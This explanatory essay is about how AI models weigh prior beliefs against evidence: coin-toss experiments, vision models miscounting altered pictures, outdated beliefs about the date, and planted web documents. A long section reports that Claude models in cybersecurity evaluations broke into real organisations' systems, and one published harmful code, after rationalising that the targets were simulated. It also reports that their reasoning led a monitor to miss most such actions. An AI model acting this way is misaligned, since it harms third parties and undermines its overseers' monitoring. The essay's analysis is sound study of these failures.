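Someone who knows nothing about a coin sees one head in two tosses. Someone else sees 20 heads in 40. Both should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. Then both see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. If every bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

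The first person's estimate rises to 14/20, or 70 per cent. The second person's rises to 33/58, or about 57 per cent. Both started with the same estimate, but the second person's moved less because it rested on 20 times as much evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate these two aspects of a belief. Its content is the prediction it gives now. Its worth in observations, which they call its weight, is the number of new observations that the belief counts for when new evidence arrives. To measure it, they gave models old tosses with various proportions of heads, then m new tosses, also with various proportions. They estimated how strongly the final answer depended on each:

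final answer = constant + a × old proportion + S × new proportion

worth in observations = m × a / S

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the old tosses are worth 16 × 64/16, or 64. If a model's answer depended on the old proportion by 0.60 (a) and on the new one by 0.36 (S), the old tosses would be worth only 16 × 0.60/0.36, or about 27.

A prior weight can be converted into a worth in observations. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of each possible bias θ of the coin is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Raising this expression to the power w multiplies both exponents by w, which gives the belief of someone who has seen w × n tosses. A prior weight of 0.4 would therefore make 64 tosses worth about 26. But a worth of 26 does not prove that the weight is 0.4, because a model that took in only 26 of the tosses and gave them full weight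 would behave the same way.

### The same 64 tosses as a record and as a summary

Li and colleagues presented the old evidence either as a record, which listed every toss in order, or as a summary, which gave the numbers of heads and tails. They told the models in the prompt that the coin's probability of heads was fixed and that the tosses were independent, so the order in the record added no information to the summary. They then asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. In every case, an ideal reasoner would count 64 old tosses as worth 64 tosses.

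Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
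| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64. Some of the figures are also averages of quite different behaviours. Qwen3-235B's worth of 100, for example, describes neither of its two main kinds of answer. When asked about the next 100 tosses after a summary, it repeated the old proportion unchanged in 74 per cent of its answers and used the new tosses in most of the rest.

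The most direct demonstration needs no fitted slopes. The researchers paired records with summaries that led a model to give almost the same probability of heads, within two percentage points. They then added 16 tosses, with either 12 heads or 4, and measured the gap between the model's two resulting estimates. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses, the gap is about 10 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B it was 10 points after either form. In Gemma-3-27B it was 15 points after a record and 24 after a summary, and in Qwen3.8-27B it was 11 after a record and 4 after a summary. Comparing only the answers given before the new tosses would have suggested that the record and the summary produced the same belief.

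This matters for assistants that replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. A summary can preserve the model's current answers but still make it change them too little or too much in response to new evidence. The direction of the error varies by model.

### Rereading instead of keeping count

Li and colleagues think that the models look back at the text at each question and work out an answer from whatever they attend to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The layout of the text therefore affects how much weight the evidence gets. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss did not respond to the 16 new tosses when they continued on the same line as the 64 old ones, but responded more strongly than it should have when they were on a separate line.

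They tested the idea by keeping a record in place but stopping all positions after it from attending to its first 48 tosses. The last 16 tosses could still attend to the first 48, so the network could have stored a count there. The record's influence on Llama's prediction fell to 34 per cent of its original strength, and its worth fell to 29 per cent. These results fit rereading, but they don't rule out that a model stores part of the count in some other way.

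A belief that no text supports should then be easy to dislodge. The researchers changed the activity of two models with 8 billion weights so that they predicted tosses as if they had seen a different record. Sixteen real tosses removed at least 76 per cent of this implanted difference, but just under 60 per cent of the difference made by a real record. A passage of similar length about a library removed none of the implanted difference. But in Qwen3.8-27B, an implanted belief lasted at least as well as one from a real record. This may be because most of that model's layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending back to it, but one such model is too few to tell.

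### Writing out the counts

If the difficulty is recovering the evidence from the text, a model should do better once it has written down the totals. Li and colleagues let three of the models reason before answering the question about the next toss. The models usually counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones and calculated the proportion from the totals. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a record or as a summary.

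Reasoning corrected the weight, but the models sometimes miscounted the tosses. In one case Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41 per cent instead of 42. The three models reached the answer that the true counts support in 64 to 79 per cent of cases after a record, and in 94 to 99 per cent after a summary, where they had nothing to count. Like the driver who had moved to the valley in mild winters, a model that miscounts has a wrong expectation but gives it the proper weight. Counting also made the answers long. After a record of 64 tosses and a set of new ones, a typical answer took between about 1,900 and 11,000 tokens, depending on the model.

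Three leading commercial models came closer to the ideal. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted the 64 tosses as 66, whether they were presented as a record or a summary, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it usually reasoned briefly before answering. Gemini 4 Argon, which nearly always answered without reasoning, weighted them as 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, weighted them as 67 to 72 when given a record but only 39 to 49 when given a summary. Outsiders cannot see how these models compute their answers, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

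Evidence that does not come as a count is harder to weigh. In another version of the task, a source stated the probability of heads, and the prompt said how often the source had been accurate in the past. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the stated probability after 16 new tosses when asked about the next 100 tosses, but it treated the same statement as worth 54 observations when asked about the next toss. Reasoning lowered the worth of such a statement to between 3 and 9 observations in the three models that Li and colleagues tested, but the models still used different methods. The most common method was to ignore the source and use only the new tosses in Qwen3.8-27B, to calculate from the new tosses how probable it was that the source was right in Qwen3-32B, and to mix the stated probability with the new tosses in proportion to the source's past accuracy in Qwen3.5-122B.

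## Altered pictures: counting the legs of a five-legged animal

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. Researchers can make a picture conflict with the model's prior by altering something familiar, such as adding a fifth leg to a wolf, and then ask the model to count the legs. The question is about the picture itself, so the right answer is five, however rare five-legged wolves are. This differs from a calculator's report, which a model has some reason to doubt because it may be wrong. A model that answers "four" may have given its prior too much weight, or information about the fifth leg may never have reached the part of the model that produces the answer.

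### From a picture to tokens

A typical vision-language model processes a picture in three steps.

1. Software divides the picture into small squares, and a network called the vision encoder turns them into lists of numbers.
2. A smaller network, the projection, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are image tokens.
3. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question and produces an answer.

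The language model has also learned from text that wolves have four legs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* that it can therefore answer either by counting the legs in the picture or by recognising the animal and recalling the usual number. Both methods give the same answer for a normal wolf, so only an altered picture can show which one the model used.

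Details can also get lost before the language model receives them. In one example from *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B received a picture of a five-legged wolf as 84 image tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. Each token stood for about 30 by 30 pixels, so one token could include parts of two legs.

### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested models on seven subjects. For the animals, they had one model list 100 well-known species and another draw each from the side, then add a leg. They kept only the pictures with clearly countable legs, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They altered the logos on cars and shoes in a similar way. They used code to add or remove a star or stripe on flags and a row or column on game boards, and to remove or replace a chess piece.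 They also used optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered pictures correctly. In the main test they were right 17 per cent of the time and gave the expected answer 76 per cent of the time. They counted the legs correctly 2 per cent of the time. The 17 per cent overstates their accuracy because it includes the illusions, where half the pictures were unaltered and a guess had an even chance of being right. On the other six subjects they averaged 11 per cent.

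"How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species, but the wording made little difference to Vo and colleagues' results. Accuracy was 16.5 per cent with "how many" questions and 17.7 per cent with instructions to count. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture added only about 2 percentage points. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar ambiguity deliberately, by showing a blue strawberry and asking either what colour it is in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are.

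The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about all the originals but only 25 per cent of the altered versions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered version, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent on the originals and 0 per cent on the altered versions. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) left such questions out of their test, *CounterCount*, because vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

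The background helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by much more, from 76 to 35 per cent, but other wrong answers replaced many of them, rising from about 7 to 27 per cent.

### How far the failure persists

CounterCount contains 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the counts small, so that wrong answers would be less likely to come from poor counting. Sixteen models chose the right answer from four options for 91.6 per cent of the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent of the altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. When the models had to give a number without seeing any options, they were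 right for 46.8 per cent of the altered pictures.

In the multiple-choice version, models chose the usual number in 77 per cent of their errors on altered pictures. They gave that number about twice as often when a part was missing as when there was an extra one. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. These models answered without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on in four of them raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

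Newer models do much better on Vo and colleagues' test. The table includes a score from *SABRE* (2026), which compares several such tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models from 2025 | 17.1% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | Vo and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.3% | *SABRE* |
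| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a sample of 128 questions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are not their companies' strongest models. Still, the failure has clearly become less common. The best model in the table gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and there are some pictures that nearly every model gets wrong. When Zhang and colleagues showed a three-legged bird to four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, the models answered "two" in all 21 attempts.

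Accuracy also depends on what the picture shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered correctly for 15 per cent of altered counting pictures but 85 per cent of altered industrial ones.

### Was the extra leg ever encoded?

The pictures are clear enough for a model to count the legs. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at each object it counts, counted them correctly in 74 per cent of Vo and colleagues' altered animals. The larger models might still have lost the extra leg in the encoder, or encoded it and answered from memory anyway.

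Vo and colleagues trained a probe on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It was right 95 per cent of the time on the encoder's output, 91 per cent after the projection and 89 per cent at the language model's last layer. The model was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. The information was apparently available throughout but had almost no effect on the answer. The probe may, however, have picked up other traces of the editing. The model also told four plain rectangles from five only 66 per cent of the time, so memory isn't its only problem.

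Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read the count at every layer of two Qwen2.5-VL models. When a model gave the usual number for an altered picture, a probe in at least one middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 50 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 62 per cent for the larger one. In the other cases, the true count may have been missing or the probes may have failed to find it.

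Zhou and colleagues also compared 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures in the smaller model. One layer at a time, they copied the model's activity at the end of the prompt from the run with the altered picture into the run with the normal one. Copying at the last layer carries over the picture's whole effect on the answer. It raised the log odds of the altered count over the usual one by an average of 0.301, which multiplies the odds by e^0.301, or about 1.35.

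The size of this change tells us something about the weight of the evidence. Both pictures in a pair show the same animal, so the prior is the same for both and cancels when we compare the final odds:

final odds for the altered picture / final odds for the normal picture = evidence factor for the altered picture / evidence factor for the normal picture

If the model favours two legs over three by 100 to 1 on the normal picture, a change by a factor of 1.35 leaves it favouring two by 74 to 1. Lowering the weight on the prior, by any amount, would not increase that factor. So an overly strong prior can't be the whole problem in this small model, because the extra leg hardly counts as evidence by the time the model answers.

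### Examples, hints and attention

Larger models seem to have more usable information about a picture than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues showed models other pictures with correct answers before the test picture. These examples add no detail to the test picture, so a model that corrects its answer after seeing them must have already encoded enough to do so, unless it guessed. The test covered animal legs, colours, the shapes of traffic signs, and the directions and positions of objects. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones. The smallest models gained less, and the examples helped less when a model lacked the visual skill the task required.

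On leg counts alone, the same model gained 29.4 points on altered pictures but lost 6.3 on normal ones. The examples included both kinds where possible, so they provided evidence that altered animals might appear. A lower prior for the usual number of legs would help with altered animals but sometimes cause errors on normal ones.

Examples helped less in Vo and colleagues' tests. They gave two models labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, said the labels were verified, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97 to 13 per cent, but only 8 per cent of its answers were right, so it still could not count the legs reliably. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent, but always answering "five" would have scored 75 per cent, because 68 of the 91 animals had five legs.

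Attention may explain part of the failure. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the counted parts was 35 per cent higher when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Artificially increasing attention to these parts, using the best of 12 settings for each model, raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points in 14 open models. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, added 4.3 points. Both results fit the view that models have visual information they don't use, but the gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures.

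### A finer view or a better procedure

Zhang and colleagues came closest to distinguishing between the two explanations, by trying to correct each fault separately. They changed Qwen3.8-27B's weights in two ways. One change gave the model more detail by using more image tokens for the same picture. The other made it count parts one by one and use that count instead of the typical number. The table shows how often each version was right about four of the pictures.

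| Picture | Original model | Finer view | Counting procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-legged wolf | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Three-legged bird | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| Shoe with four stripes instead of three | 2 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |

The original image tokens for the wolf probably carried so little detail that even an ideal reasoner might have answered "four". When a finer view increased the number of tokens from 84 to 2,124, the model found the fifth leg without any counting procedure.

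The model had the opposite fault with the Audi logo. Even with four times as many tokens for the logo, it still named the brand and counted four rings. The counting procedure usually corrected the answer even with the original tokens, so those tokens must have carried enough information. With both the extra tokens and the procedure, the one wrong answer was six rings, so the procedure could also lead to overcounting.

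The researchers chose these pictures partly because the two changes together solved them, so the pictures cannot show how common each fault is. On all 128 questions, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 78.4 per cent with the finer view, to 81.0 per cent with the procedure and to 91.1 per cent with both. The combined gain of 16.4 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 10 points, which suggests that some pictures require both changes. This might also explain why Vo and colleagues gained only about 3 points by tripling the width of their pictures, since more detail is little help to a model that answers from memory.

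### Comparison with the hollow mask

The hollow mask and the five-legged wolf are both familiar objects with a detail that contradicts expectations, and similar changes make that detail easier to detect. Moving closer to the mask strengthens the depth cues, and using more image tokens strengthens the evidence for a fifth leg. Turning the mask upside down makes it less like a familiar face, and removing the background makes a picture's subject harder to recognise.

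People who know that the mask is hollow still see a normal face, but warning models that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy on CounterCount by 4.3 points. The counting procedure helped far more with the Audi logo. A model's expectation about the number of rings can affect its answer after it has encoded the picture, at a stage that instructions can also influence.

People are also less easily misled by an extra leg than by a hollow mask, if they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed their animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs correctly for half the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34 per cent. After 2 seconds, they counted correctly for 94 per cent and gave the usual number for 5 per cent.

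## Real events taken for fiction and real systems taken for a simulation

A language model also has expectations about its own situation, such as what year it is and whether the systems it deals with are real. A mistake about these is harder to correct than a mistake about the number of legs on a wolf, because it affects how the model interprets everything else it reads. For example, a model that is too sure of the year may dismiss a news article with a later date as fake instead of using the date to correct itself.

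### Gemini 3 and the date

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. He told the model the date, but it insisted the year was still 2024, the last year its training data covered. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes, accused him of trying to trick it and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 looked up the headlines, found they were true and apologised.

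It was partly reasonable to give the same headlines more weight when they came from a search. A user can forge a screenshot in minutes, but few people could make a search tool return many consistent false news stories. If the model began with odds of 10,000 to 1 for 2024, a screenshot with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of 2025 would leave the odds at 100 to 1 for 2024, while search results with a ratio of a million would shift them to 100 to 1 for 2025. Kawada and Kellis also found that models gave more weight to values from tools than to values from users.

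The "dead giveaways" are harder to defend. The news was real, so Gemini 3 probably saw signs of forgery because it already believed the images were fake. An expectation can justify doubt about a document, but because that doubt comes from the expectation, a model that treats it as new evidence counts its prior twice.

Search did not always remove the suspicion. In February 2026 a user of Gemini 3 Pro posted extracts from its reasoning, the text that a model writes before it answers. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model took the 2026 dates in its search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", then gave the right name. On another question it concluded that the results were simulated and that someone was testing it, and it took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as support for this. The user reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable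 answer, so the main harm was wasted work.

### What year a model should expect

A company collects text, trains a model on it, tests the model and releases it, and people then use it for months or years. Nearly every conversation therefore takes place after the training data end. Gemini 3's data ended around the turn of 2025, and Google released the model on 18 November 2025. If people used it at a steady rate for a year after its release, 12 per cent of conversations took place in 2025, 88 per cent in 2026 and none in 2024. Without any other information, the model's best guess at the current year would have been 2026.

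Correcting this mistake requires a better prior, as with the driver who had only known mild winters. Changing the prior's weight cannot correct it. At a weight of 0.5, odds of 10,000 to 1 for 2024 over 2025 shrink to 100 to 1, and at a weight of zero they become even, but no positive weight makes 2025 more likely than 2024. A lower weight would let evidence overturn the belief sooner, but if it also applied to the model's sound beliefs, it would weaken them too.

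It is not obvious where a model holds its prior about the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to estimate which year a model treats as current. One method uses unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. The researchers tried successive years and took the first for which present and future forms, such as "is" and "will", were more probable than past ones. In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the estimated year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

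The second way is to ask the model what year it is, for example by requesting a story that starts with the current year. While two OLMo2 models were still learning from general text, their answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, although the text ran to 2023. They settled on 2023 only after further training on example instructions and answers, in which 2023 was the most common year.

The two estimates respond differently to correction. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6 per cent of trials, but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on examples with altered years moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models. Editing the network's weights could change either estimate, but changing one did not change the other. A model can therefore give the right date and still choose its verbs as if it were an earlier year.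 Choosing a verb is very different from judging whether a news report is genuine, but the result makes it less surprising that a date in the prompt didn't resolve the question for Gemini 3 Pro.

### No record of an attack on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press had a report online by 8:35 that morning, US Eastern time (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). A little before nine, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered that it hadn't happened and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still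 president "as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

The wrong answers treated a missing record as evidence that nothing had happened. That inference works for events before the training data end. If American troops had captured a president in 2015, a model's training data would almost certainly mention it, so finding no trace would count heavily against the story. But a model has no record of an event after its data end, whether or not the event happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing record is not evidence either way. This version of ChatGPT had training data up to September 2024, more than 15 months before the attack.

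*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). On 5 January it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the errors came from the decision whether to search. Marcus had already got a correct answer within hours and supposed that OpenAI had patched the problem. Perplexity's spokesperson said instead that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and spent less computation on it.

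If the Tow Center's explanation is right, ChatGPT never saw the news reports, so the problem was not that it gave them too little weight. A wrong belief about the date can also keep a model from seeing such reports. A model that thinks its knowledge is current has little reason to search, and so never finds the evidence that would correct it. Companies do not disclose how their chatbots decide when to search, so it is unclear how often this happens.

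### Chatbots that do search

Chatbots can handle recent news well under better conditions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them for two weeks in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions generated each day from that day's BBC News stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that took real news for satire in its reasoning, still answered 93.7 per cent correctly. Three others also scored above 90 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash (95.6), Grok 4 (95.0) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4). GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0.

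Search was on and each question stated the date, which removed the two main obstacles. The answer options also helped. With search off, the chatbots still scored between 51 and 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options. On a separate day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 per cent on average without the options. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

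Suzgun and colleagues also changed details in some questions to give them a false premise. Accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented facts 64 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was therefore right not to accept a question about an improbable event automatically, but it should have checked the premise before rejecting it.

### When the prompt supplies the expectation

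In four cybersecurity tests of Claude models, the false expectation came from the prompt, in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, also published harmful code on a public software site.

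Anthropic first explained three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's disposition to act as it should). The models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Cybersecurity evaluations often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone would not have shown that anything was wrong. On this view, the models had a wrong prior but gave it roughly the right weight.

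In September, after more experiments and the discovery of the fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It instead attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It added that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

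New copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the run on its own, judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the results as real in its reasoning after only 1 per cent of its actions. After 72 per cent, it had described them as part of the simulation. After the rest, it had not addressed whether they were real.

This gap does not prove bias, because the new copies had not read that they were in a simulation. Someone who knows that a fire drill is due at noon is right to take the alarm less seriously than someone who doesn't. The change over time is stronger evidence of bias. The prompt stayed the same while signs of a real internet accumulated, so the model should have become more likely to think its actions had real effects. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked about this. Soon after the model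 committed to its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged possible real effects. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by its 250th action and was near zero when the model published the code.

Later in the run, the software for a second time replaced the earlier text with a summary, and the figure jumped back to about 40 per cent. In the coin-toss experiments, too, a summary and a full record of the same evidence affected a model differently.

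The model also changed its estimates without new evidence. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent. When challenged like this after admitting some possibility of harm, it claimed certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

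Mythos 5's explanation could also mislead other models. Anthropic later gave the transcript to a monitor, another Claude model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 1 per cent when it could.

An outdated belief about the year played a part here too. According to Anthropic's July account, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. In another of the incidents, an internal research model considered whether it was inside a sealed copy of the world set in the future.

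### What would have changed the models' behaviour

To find out which evidence mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. The table shows the results for the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Model | What it assumed | What made little difference | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Stronger signs that the systems were real | A statement that the system was live and not a replica |
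| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems belonged to other contestants | Most of its own checks | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company was years old | A message that it was not allowed access |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs, and stronger signs of reality raised this to about 88 per cent. But it acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only the explicit statement stopped it from continuing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs. This is odd as a response to evidence, since a line of text is far easier to add to a simulation than a convincing imitation of a working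 internet. The statement may have worked because it left the model no way to justify continuing.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real company, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. But it also answered 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. An observation can only change a model's behaviour if it bears on the belief that the behaviour depends on, so the record of the company's age made no difference. Opus 4.7 still acted against the system in about two thirds of runs. A notice on the system that access was forbidden cut this to 23 per cent, and a message from the operator cut it to zero.

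The internal research model stopped on its own after it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that its newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, and it never did so when the company's name was fictional.

A wish to finish the task, or something that worked like one, seems to have helped the explanation persist. In one experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. When the offer applied just after the original target had gone offline, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it applied later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6,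 the model in the fourth incident, tried to quit eight times, but the command did not work. It then broke into outside systems, which it took for part of the exercise.

### Why "this is a test" can absorb almost any evidence

The hypothesis "this is a test" is vague enough to cover both a handful of fake machines and a perfect copy of the internet. If a model finds something that a handful of fake machines couldn't produce, it can still conclude that it is in a test by assuming a more elaborate one.

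Under Bayes' rule, a model can explain evidence that a system is real by supposing a more elaborate test, but that version was much less probable to begin with. In an example with invented numbers, a model is 99 per cent sure that it is in a test, and then sees thousands of working websites with genuine security certificates.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | Final probability |
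|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a few fake machines | 98.9% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Test with a copy of the whole internet | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 9% |
| Real internet | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 90% |

The probability of a test should fall from 99 to 10 per cent. If a model switches to the hypothesis that it is in a perfect copy of the internet but keeps the 99 per cent it had given to tests in general, no further observation can correct the error. The real internet and a perfect copy predict the same evidence, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. Gemini 3 made a similar error about the date if it first thought that a user might forge one screenshot and ended up just as confident that articles, images and search results were all forged.

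Probability theory also provides a check on this kind of reasoning. For any result that might look either genuine or fake,

P(test) = P(test | looks genuine) × P(looks genuine) + P(test | looks fake) × P(looks fake)

A model's probability that it is being tested, before it runs a check, should equal the weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. If it starts at 99 per cent and a genuine-looking result would leave it there, a fake-looking result must leave it there too. So a model can't consistently dismiss every genuine certificate and still take a suspiciously fast reply as proof of a simulation. The internal research model described 38 per cent of its observations as signs of a simulation and 31 per cent as signs of a real system, while a separate copy classed 66 per cent of them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic pointed out the double standard, the model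 conceded at least part of it every time, and it changed its conclusion in 28 per cent of its answers.

The suspicion may have been sensible during training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. As with the training year, an expectation that was accurate during training became wrong after deployment.

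This makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the situation was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

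A model doesn't have to settle the question in order to act well. If there is a probability p that its target is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × benefit in a test > p × harm to a real target

If the chance that the target was real was 5 per cent, as Mythos 5 estimated, going ahead would be justified only if the benefit of completing the exercise was more than a nineteenth of the harm of attacking a real organisation. Even at 1 per cent, the benefit would have to be more than a ninety-ninth of the harm.

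## How much weight a document deserves when it may have been planted

A planted document is one that someone wrote or placed to make a reader adopt a false answer. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about his supposedly world-class skill at eating hot dogs. Futurism reported that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Claude was not fooled. A reader who knows that such posts exist should believe any single post less, and can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less.

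### The likelihood ratio of a suspect document

Suppose a question has 21 possible answers, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject considers them equally probable. The prior odds of any one answer are then 1 to 20. The reader finds a document asserting one of the answers and makes three assumptions about its origin.

1. Honest authors wrote a share 1 − e of the documents on this question. They are right with probability r, and their mistakes fall evenly on the n wrong answers.
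2. Someone planted the remaining share e.
3. The planter pushes this particular answer if it is false. If it is true, the planter pushes something else.

If the claim is true, only an honest document can assert it, which happens with probability (1 − e) × r. If the claim is false, the document is either an honest mistake that happened to land on this answer or a planted text. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

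likelihood ratio = (1 − e) × r / [(1 − e) × (1 − r)/n + e]

The table uses r = 0.95 and n = 20.

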